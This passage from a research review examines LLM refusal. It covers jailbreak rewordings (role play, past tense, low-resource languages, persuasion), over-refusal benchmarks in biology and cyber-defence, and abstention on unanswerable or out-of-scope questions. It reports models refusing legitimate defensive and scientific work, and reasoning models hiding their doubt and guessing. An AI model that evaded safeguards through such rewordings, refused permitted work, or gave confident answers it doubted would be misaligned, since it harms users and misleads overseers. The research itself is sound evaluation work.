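The same model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the requests to preserve their intent and judged whether the responses still served it. Three human experts checked 100 responses, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority verdict on safety for 90% of them and on practicality for 94%. The experts agreed with one another less often, on 82% for safety and 77% for practicality. They didn't check the rewrites, so their review doesn't establish that the reworded requests were as harmful as the originals.

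Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if one in four of the "unsafe" verdicts on the AdvBench rewrites were wrong, the rate of unsafe responses would still be about 66%. A more serious doubt is that the rewrites may ask for something milder than the original requests, in which case a model that answers them may be making a reasonable distinction.

The original requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that another study had treated as harmful, and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A better check would ask human raters to judge how much harm a full answer to each original and rewrite could do, with the requests unlabeled and in mixed order.

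### Results from 2026

The newest of these studies found a smaller gap, which was reversed for some models. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues published results for eight open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They compared plain versions of 264 harmful requests, covering eleven kinds of harm, with versions disguised by published jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

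The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of only 3.3 points. This contrast may exaggerate the effect of size, because Maple and colleagues chose the jailbreak settings that worked best on three trial models, and one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, was also among the smaller models they tested.

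A negative gap doesn't necessarily show good judgement. The model may have failed to understand the disguised request, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help to detect the second case, but the benchmark uses only harmful ones.

The rate of unsafe responses varied widely with the kind of rewording. It was 35.7% for role play and ready-made templates, 32.8% for structured wrappers, and 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct attempts to override the rules and small changes to the text. These rates give some support to the idea that the fictional setting contributed to Golchin and Wetter's result, although the two studies used different models, requests and judges.

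Topics with low rates of unsafe responses to plain requests had much higher rates when the requests were disguised. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. Across all eleven kinds of harm, rates for disguised requests ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, so these topics clearly lost most of the advantage they appeared to have on plain requests. The plain rate for violent crime is imprecise because it is based on just 3 unsafe responses out of 192.

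The scorer is the weakest part of this study. On a set of human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe responses that often on the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, twice the average the benchmark reports for disguised requests. These error rates therefore can't apply to the whole benchmark, perhaps because the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If the scorer makes more mistakes on disguised requests than on plain ones, the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller than 7.57 points.

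The newest closed model in either this benchmark or Golchin and Wetter's study is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so neither covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

### Style, dialect and language

People also reword requests by using slang or their own language, without trying to deceive a model. Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on the 20 variants in SORRY-Bench. The table shows the share of the original requests that four of these models carried out, followed by the percentage-point change for each variant.

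| Wording | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, % | 30 | 35 | 18 | 67 |
| Question | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 | −4 | −11 |
| Uncommon dialect | +14 | +10 | −4 | 0 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
| Role play | +5 | +8 | 0 | +30 |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +43 | +67 | +13 |
| French | +2 | +8 | +8 | +7 |
| Tamil | +1 | +34 | +56 | −49 |
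| Morse code | −20 | −35 | −18 | −65 |

Rewording harmful requests with technical terms or persuasion made all eight models more compliant, but slang made some more compliant and others less. A single score for robustness to wording would hide this difference. Persuasion also adds an argument to the request, so it tests more than a change in wording.

Mistral 7B carried out far fewer requests in Tamil and Morse code because it mostly failed to understand them. SORRY-Bench also counts nonsensical answers as refusals, so the large negative numbers don't show better safety.

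Newer work on language avoids some of this confusion by also testing harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small instruction-following models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer.

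The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, which gives a refusal discrimination (J) of about 0.34. Their refusals still distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some extent, but much less reliably than the English results suggest. The gap varied by model. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma 2 9B and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

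These figures measure refusal rather than harm. A confused answer in Khmer may count as a failure to refuse even if it helps nobody, so this method can overstate the danger, whereas SORRY-Bench's method understates it. Accurate scoring also requires someone who knows the language. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusal in English and Somali, a native-speaking author checks a sample of the judge's verdicts.

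Larger models may have a smaller gap. For example, GPT-4o's rates for five other languages in 2024 were within four points of its rate for English. But *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the problem as most acute in models built around lower-resource languages, such as Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indic languages. Speakers of those languages are the most likely to use such models.

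### Alarming words or gaps in training?

If models refuse mainly because of alarming words, they should answer harmful requests that lack those words and refuse harmless requests that contain them. Golchin and Wetter's results fit the first prediction, and Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest fit the second. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that rewording requests in the past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain more alarming words. But alarming words can't be the whole explanation, because a past-tense question can still name the weapon or the crime, and GPT-4o answered most past-tense questions.

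Another possibility is that refusal training included too few requests in the new form. The fine-tuning experiment supports this, because a few hundred past-tense examples also improved refusal on requests the model hadn't been trained on. However, the experiment shows only that adding such examples can close the gap, not that a lack of them caused it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal carries over between languages because models represent them similarly, but fails to carry over between tenses because models represent those differently.

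Aziz and colleagues' results complicate this account. They defined a "harmfulness direction" as the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. When they removed this direction, refusals fell sharply. A direction derived from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones. In most cases, the probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one was above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower in these languages than in English, and the model often failed to refuse them. When they strengthened the activity along this direction, many of the refusals returned.

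So a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The o1 models seem to have done something similar when requests were worded in the past tense, since summaries of their reasoning sometimes mentioned possible harm before treating the question as historical. The internal evidence is also limited, because the harmfulness direction may partly track alarming words if the harmless prompts contain few of them.

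A test could separate these explanations by sending four versions of each request: the original, one with only the alarming words replaced, one with only the setting made fictional, and one with both changes. If alarming words drive refusal, replacing them alone should cause most of the drop in refusals. If fiction matters more, changing the setting alone should cause most of it. An ordinary paraphrase that keeps the alarming words and the setting would show how much any rewording changes the result. Harmless requests in the same versions would show whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just reacts to style.

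Researchers could test the training explanation by training a model to refuse harmful requests reworded in one way, then measuring how often it refuses requests reworded in another. If the model improves only on the kind of rewording it was trained on, a lack of training examples is the likelier cause. If it improves on both without refusing more harmless requests, the training has probably taught it to act on harm it could already detect.

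## Does a model that refuses harmful requests still answer harmless and specialist ones?

Models that refuse harmful requests equally often can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. In a 2026 test on biology, two models refused every clearly dangerous request, but one refused 3% of the harmless requests and the other refused 91%. Among earlier models, the two refusal rates rose together more consistently, though there were large exceptions.

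### The trade-off in earlier models

Cui and colleagues tested 32 instruction-following models on OR-Bench's toxic prompts and on its hard set of roughly 1,000 harmless prompts. The Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

A simplified picture shows what a correlation like this implies. Suppose a model estimates how harmful each request is and refuses if the estimate exceeds a threshold t. The estimates form a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless requests and another centred on d for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

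R(harmful) = Φ(d − t) and R(harmless) = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The parameter d measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and a lower t makes the model more cautious. If all models had the same d and differed only in t, the correlation would be exactly 1. A correlation of 0.89 is consistent with these models differing more in caution than in judgement.

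A tester can't tell from the refusal rate on harmful requests alone how often a model refuses harmless ones. A model with d = 2 and t = 0 refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. A model with d = 4 and t = 2 refuses the same share of harmful requests but only 2.3% of harmless ones.

Cui and colleagues also gave four models a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones, which lowered its refusal discrimination (J). Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only about 10 points on harmless ones, so its J increased.

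The correlation may be partly an artefact, because people disagree about whether the prompts OR-Bench labels harmless really are. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed their automatic filter are toxic. But in *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 volunteers judged a sample of the hard prompts and rated about half of them harmful. The hard prompts may well be harmful more often than average, since Cui and colleagues chose ones that at least three leading models had refused. If many of them are borderline, the two lists would correlate because they partly measure the same thing.

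### One biology task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* reduces this ambiguity by varying the risk of a request while keeping the task the same. It has 47 matched triples of protein-design requests. The requests in one triple ask for proteins that bind to a human cell receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin, respectively. (Another benchmark with the same name tests refusal of unanswerable questions.)

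Public databases and official lists determine each request's risk level. Harmless requests involve human proteins with no biosecurity flag, and borderline ones involve dangerous pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium. "Dual-use" requests involve toxins, organisms that need the highest level of containment, or organisms on the US government's list of restricted agents.

Matching matters because models refuse some tasks more than others, whatever the target. If the dangerous requests included more enzyme design than the harmless ones, a model that often refused enzyme design would appear to recognise danger. Matched triples avoid this imbalance because every task appears once at each level. The match isn't perfect, since the requests in the paper's printed example also name different software and specify different binding strengths.

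Each of the 19 models responded to every request five times, and a panel of judge models classified the responses. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

A separate set of 15 requests tests whether models refuse what they clearly should. Each request asks for a procedure to make something more harmful and gives no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of them. *RefusalBench*'s online leaderboard later listed a ninth model that did so, Claude Opus 4.8, but two of the three judges had changed by then.

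| Model | Clearly dangerous refused, % | Dual-use refused, % | Harmless refused, % | J, clearly dangerous vs harmless | J, dual-use vs harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 81.7 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 32.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 32.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
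| Claude Opus 4.8 | at least 95 | 100 | 57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 87.7 | 57.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 76.6 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Seven of these models refused 100% of the clearly dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 3.0% to 91.5%. The 100% scores are imprecise because they are based on only 15 different requests. A model that refuses 82% of such requests in general would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 15.

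A low over-refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones either. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.4% of the harmless requests, but it also refused only 1.3% of the clearly dangerous ones.

J depends heavily on the choice of harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.92 with the clearly dangerous requests and 0.13 with the dual-use ones. It refused or deflected 17.0% of the dual-use requests and partly answered another 64.3%. The low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure, because these requests describe legitimate research and a biosecurity expert might want some of them answered. Grok 4.20 ranks first with either set of requests.

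Over-refusal can also change sharply between versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. *RefusalBench* calls this a regression rather than a safety improvement. But Opus 4.6 already refused all of the dual-use and clearly dangerous requests, so its score on those could not improve, and the benchmark doesn't test resistance to jailbreaks.

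### The model or the service around it?

Of the factors *RefusalBench* examined, the model's provider was the strongest predictor of refusal. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of the harmless requests and 93.1% of the borderline ones, while other providers' models refused 12.9% and 16.5%. After adjustment for task and risk, the odds of refusal (the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. This estimate is imprecise because there were only four Anthropic models, and the 95% interval that allows for this runs from 5.7 to 77.6.

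*RefusalBench* attributes the difference to the access route, the whole service through which a user reaches a model, including any filters on requests or responses. All of Anthropic's refusals of the clearly dangerous requests were content-filter notices. On the main test, the judges gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Across four alternative system prompts, the overall refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies.

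This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't send the same requests to the same model by two routes. If the interpretation is right, a refusal score describes a service rather than a model, so a company that runs the same model behind different filters would need to measure it again.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

RefusalBench uses requests generated from templates. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate defensive purpose. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

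| Requests compared | Refused, % |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2 |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8 |
| Without such a statement | 11.6 |
| Requests with authorisation, after a model rewrote them to remove it | 13.7 |

The models most often refused requests for some of the most useful defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system's settings and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

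The comparison by vocabulary is hard to trust because the scorer searches responses for fixed phrases. Its list includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. In a check of 200 responses, the scorer counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues treat their refusal rates as upper bounds and consider the patterns sound. But if the scorer mistakes answers about attacks for refusals more often than it does other answers, it also inflates the difference between the two groups.

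The groups also contain different requests, so those with attack vocabulary may involve riskier tasks. The rewritten requests offer a better comparison, but Campbell and colleagues describe them as requests that the models had refused. If the researchers didn't also rewrite requests that the models had answered, the refusal rate could only fall, and chance alone would lower it somewhat.

The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, is for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. Judging from the published percentages, this group contained only about ten requests, so the result is at best weak evidence that stating authorisation increases refusals. There is no sign that it reduced them.

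### How far tests of over-refusal agree

A model's over-refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts is a poor guide to its rate on others, and the same is true of refusal scores on harmful prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same eight models on five sets of prompts that look harmful but aren't. The table gives refusal rates in percent for five of the models.

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | PHTest | OKTest | FalseReject |
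|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.1 | 17.6 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 15.6 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 18.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts on FalseReject, 13.2% on XSTest, and a smaller share still on OR-Bench. Much of the difference probably comes from how the benchmarks' developers chose the prompts. For FalseReject, one language model kept rewriting prompts to make them look more dangerous while another checked that they were harmless, and the developers kept only prompts that at least one of four test models refused.

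Prompt selection can matter as much within one benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.5% refusal rate comes from a random sample of OR-Bench, but Cui and colleagues report 43.8% on the benchmark's hard subset. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that refusal also rose sharply for Llama 2 on prompts selected because models could barely classify them as safe, but stayed fairly stable for DeepSeek-R1.

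The models' rankings carry over better than their refusal rates. Across all eight models, the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published figures, is 0.93 between the OR-Bench and FalseReject rates and about 0.6 between XSTest and FalseReject. Both values are uncertain with so few models, but these tests are probably more useful to a buyer for choosing the less restrictive of two models than for estimating how often it will refuse.

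### Do models refuse the same harmless prompts?

Models with similar over-refusal rates may refuse different prompts. In the FalseReject data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, which made up more than half of the test. Some of this overlap would be expected by chance. The published overlaps imply that Claude refused at least 43% of the whole test, so it would refuse at least 43% of the prompts GPT-4.5 refused even if the two models' refusals were unrelated. For Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3, the overlap was higher, with other models also refusing over 80% of the prompts each one refused.

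ORFuzz automatically searches for harmless prompts that models refuse. It starts from known examples, rewrites them repeatedly, and keeps the changes that make a chosen model refuse something a judge model considers harmless. On average, 7.0% of its prompts succeeded, ranging from 1.3% for Phi-3.5 to 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Prompts that ORFuzz found by testing Phi-3.5 and Mistral 7B often made other models refuse, while those it found with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did so less often. Differences in how cautious the models are could explain part of this. If a permissive model such as Mistral refuses a harmless prompt, stricter models are likely to refuse it too, whereas a strict model also refuses many prompts that others accept.

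ORFuzz also released 1,855 of its prompts as a benchmark, and ten models refused 63.6% of them on average. This figure overstates how well refusals carry over. ORFuzz kept only prompts that at least three of its five original models had refused, so the average for those five should be at least 60% by construction. The other five are Qwen models and versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they are related to two of the original models. Agreement was much rarer on prompts not selected for it. In ORFuzz's sample from XSTest and OR-Bench, only nine harmless prompts were refused by at least three of the five original models.

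### Policy or error?

A developer could reply that refusing harmless requests in biology or security is a deliberate policy. Let p be the chance that a requester will misuse an answer, H the harm the answer would then add, and B its benefit to a legitimate user. Refusing is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is 10,000 times as large as B, refusing is better once p exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The policy could therefore be right even if nearly all the users it refuses are legitimate.

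Developers also struggle to estimate p. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate.

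This argument is strongest for dual-use requests and weaker for routine work on human proteins, where an answer probably adds little harm. It can't justify Kimi K2.6's results on this test. Kimi refused fewer dual-use requests than Claude Opus 4.6 and nearly three times as many harmless ones, so it did worse however the two errors are weighted.

If refusals follow a policy, they should depend on the risk of the request and stay the same when rewording leaves that risk unchanged. Some of the biology results are consistent with refusals depending on risk. Even for human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, which is closer to making something. But *RefusalBench* didn't test whether rewording the requests changed the refusals, and it acknowledges that keywords could still explain the pattern.

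Other results look more like errors. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the requests about human proteins and 51.9% of those about dangerous pathogens. The difference could be chance, but a policy based on biological risk should have led to clearly more refusals for the pathogen requests. In the cyber-defence study, claims of authorisation made refusal more likely. A developer might reasonably ignore a claim it can't verify, but it is harder to see why the claim should increase refusals, unless attackers make such claims more often than defenders do.

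Better evidence would start with a written policy, published before the test, that lets outsiders predict which requests a model should refuse. Experts who don't know how the models responded could then label each request, and refusals that contradict both the policy and the experts would count as errors. Studying verified users would help test whether models refuse because the developer can't tell who is asking. If that is the main reason, refusals should fall once the developer has confirmed that the user works in a legitimate laboratory or security team.

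## Does refusing harmful requests predict refusing unanswerable or out-of-scope ones?

How reliably a model refuses harmful requests probably doesn't predict very well whether it will refuse unanswerable or out-of-scope ones. Models that reliably refuse harmful requests often invent answers to questions that have none, and many help with tasks outside their assigned scope. The evidence is mostly indirect, because most studies test only one kind of refusal.

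A clinic's appointment assistant could have three reasons to refuse. If a user asks how to poison someone, an answer would be harmful. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight, the model lacks information. If a user wants help with fractions homework, the request is harmless and easy, but it isn't the assistant's job. To refuse correctly, the model has to judge whether an answer would cause harm in the first case, whether it has enough information in the second, and whether its instructions cover the request in the third. Researchers usually call the second kind of refusal abstention, and they also count it as abstention when the model asks for the missing fact.

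### Questions that the documents can't answer

Companies often connect a model to a search system and tell it to answer only from the documents the search returns. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse when those documents can't support an answer. It is unrelated to the biology benchmark of the same name.

The starting set had 100 questions that leading models could answer from a single passage and 100 that draw on several documents. Language models then altered the questions or documents, following one of 176 written instructions each time. The alterations introduce six types of uncertainty, each at three intensities. A competent model should answer despite low-intensity uncertainty but refuse when the intensity is medium or high. In one example, a question about when the East India Company took control of India is changed to ask about "the company",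 and the passage now also mentions the Dutch East India Company.

Four models generated the altered cases, and only those approved by all four were kept. This left 1,600 single-passage cases and 1,506 multi-document cases. A human expert checked 180 of each type and accepted 93.1% and 88.3% of them, respectively.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy of over 30 models on single passages, at 73.0%. With several documents it scored only 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These figures count a refusal as correct only if the model also names the right reason. The table shows the two errors separately, averaged across models.

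| Problem | Answered anyway, one passage, % | Right reason, one passage, % | Answered anyway, several documents, % | Right reason, several documents, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Contradiction | 12.3 | 82.7 | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| Missing information | 11.5 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| False premise | 4.3 | 53.2 | 11.9 | 53.3 |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7 | 7.6 | 52.8 | 2.7 |
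| Opinion or prediction | 9.5 | 49.5 | 33.3 | 26.1 |

When given one passage, models refused about 94% of the questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, such as a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries. They named the right reason for fewer than 8%, usually saying that information was missing. Few users would mind that mistake. More seriously, models answered 57% of the questions with missing information when given several documents, compared with 12% when given one passage. So even within this benchmark, abstention on one half is a poor guide to abstention on the other.

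GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable single-passage questions, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones, so its refusal discrimination (J) was below 0.36. Models that refused more unanswerable questions also tended to refuse more answerable ones (the correlation between the rates of missed and wrongful refusals was −0.78). This is similar to the trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests.

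Muhamed and colleagues' evidence on scale is mixed, although they conclude that neither scale nor extended reasoning improves refusal. Refusal accuracy stayed below 17% for Qwen 1.5 models of every size, but roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the OLMo models. The result on reasoning comes only from Claude Sonnet 4, which gained less than one point from up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

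### Assistants told to stay within a task

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to turn each model into 21 different assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do. Every assistant gets 50 questions within its task and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. The out-of-scope questions appear first in plain form and then disguised to resemble the assistant's usual work. For example, a fractions exercise becomes a request to classify a customer's transaction for a compliance audit. The test also exists in Chinese and Hindi.

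Let A be the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R the average of its refusal rates on the plain and disguised off-topic questions. Then

operational safety = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Like J, this score is 0 for a model that accepts everything or refuses everything. The table gives English results for the larger model from each of the six open families and four closed models.

| Model | In-scope accepted, % | Plain off-topic refused, % | Disguised off-topic refused, % | Operational safety |
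|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
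| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of FalseReject's harmless prompts but only 7.9% of the plainly off-topic questions here. A model can thus be very cautious about prompts that look dangerous and still rarely refuse questions outside its assigned task.

Lei and colleagues call all of the open models highly unsafe in this sense, which is a strong label for answering a maths question. They argue, plausibly, that a model that can't keep to a simple boundary can't be trusted with a complicated policy, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Some of the disguised questions may also be within the assistant's scope. Lei and colleagues checked that each still had the same answer, but an assistant that handles accounts might reasonably convert a number for an audit.

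Two remedies each add an instruction after the user's message. The first is to focus on the system prompt again before responding, and the second is to restate the question in its simplest form and then respond. The first raised Llama 3.3 70B's operational safety score by 41 points, to 95.0. The model's refusal of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of in-scope questions. The second remedy raised its operational safety score by 23 points.

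The first remedy doesn't help every model. It cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.7% to 37.1%, which lowered its overall score by 13 points. Mistral 24B gained 8 points in English but lost 37 in Chinese and 48 in Hindi. A company would have to test the remedy on its own model and in its users' languages.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model less likely to refuse others in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues retested a human-resources assistant just after it had answered a disguised off-topic question. With Llama 3.3 70B, the refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones.

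### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that work through a problem first were less likely to abstain when a fact was missing. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing context, outdated facts or no known answer. It measures the share of these questions on which a model abstains, as scored by a judge model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

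Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-following models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in maths and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but left it out of their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model.

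The usual reward in reasoning training could explain this. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If its guess has probability p of being right, the average reward for guessing is p, so guessing is never worse than saying "I don't know".

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this explanation. Ordinary reinforcement training on maths cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. If q is the chance that a problem is unanswerable, abstaining now earns q and guessing earns (1 − q) × p, so abstaining is better when

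q > (1 − q) × p

The threshold is one in three for a model that solves half of the answerable problems. After this training, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems fell from 90% to 85%.

Refusal of unanswerable questions also rose outside maths, reaching 99% on general knowledge, compared with 9% after ordinary training. This may be transfer, but Song and colleagues report no results for answerable general-knowledge questions, so the model may just have refused more questions of every kind.

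In most later work, reasoning models also abstain less. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares six pairs of small and mid-sized models and reports a much larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace, but kept reasoning and often supplied a number of their own. A reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point raised abstention by roughly 15 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points.

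*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot instructions that a model should question, such as a request to fetch an object that isn't there. Six models abstained on 9.2% to 39.0% of these instructions, and GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

The results from OffTopicEval are less uniform. Turning on reasoning lowered refusal rates on plain off-topic questions for five of seven Qwen-3 models, with the 32B model falling from 96.5% to 37.9%. But it raised them from 81.9% to 99.5% for the 30B model and from 59.6% to 92.1% for the 4B model. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model to reason.

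Current models still distinguish poorly between answerable and unanswerable questions in at least one specialist field. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The abstention rates therefore mostly reflect how readily each model abstains in general. Astra abstained more than any other model, yet its J was only 0.11.

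### A shared internal signal

If one internal mechanism produced every refusal, scores on harmful requests might still help predict the other kinds. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for such a mechanism in small open models. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One set contains requests for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a private neighbour, the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

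A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, Son and colleagues calculated one direction for knowledge refusal and another for safety refusal, much as Aziz and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In each of the six models, the similarity between the two refusal directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

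They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the internal activity to predict whether a question belongs to the refused group. The table shows each probe's accuracy on both kinds of question. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on safety questions | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusal | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

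The safety probe worked about as well on knowledge questions as on safety questions, but the knowledge probe did little better than chance on safety questions. Two newer models and a second set of questions based on XSTest gave similar results. Son and colleagues suggest that whether a model will refuse is determined first, and the reason for refusing is determined only in its last layers.

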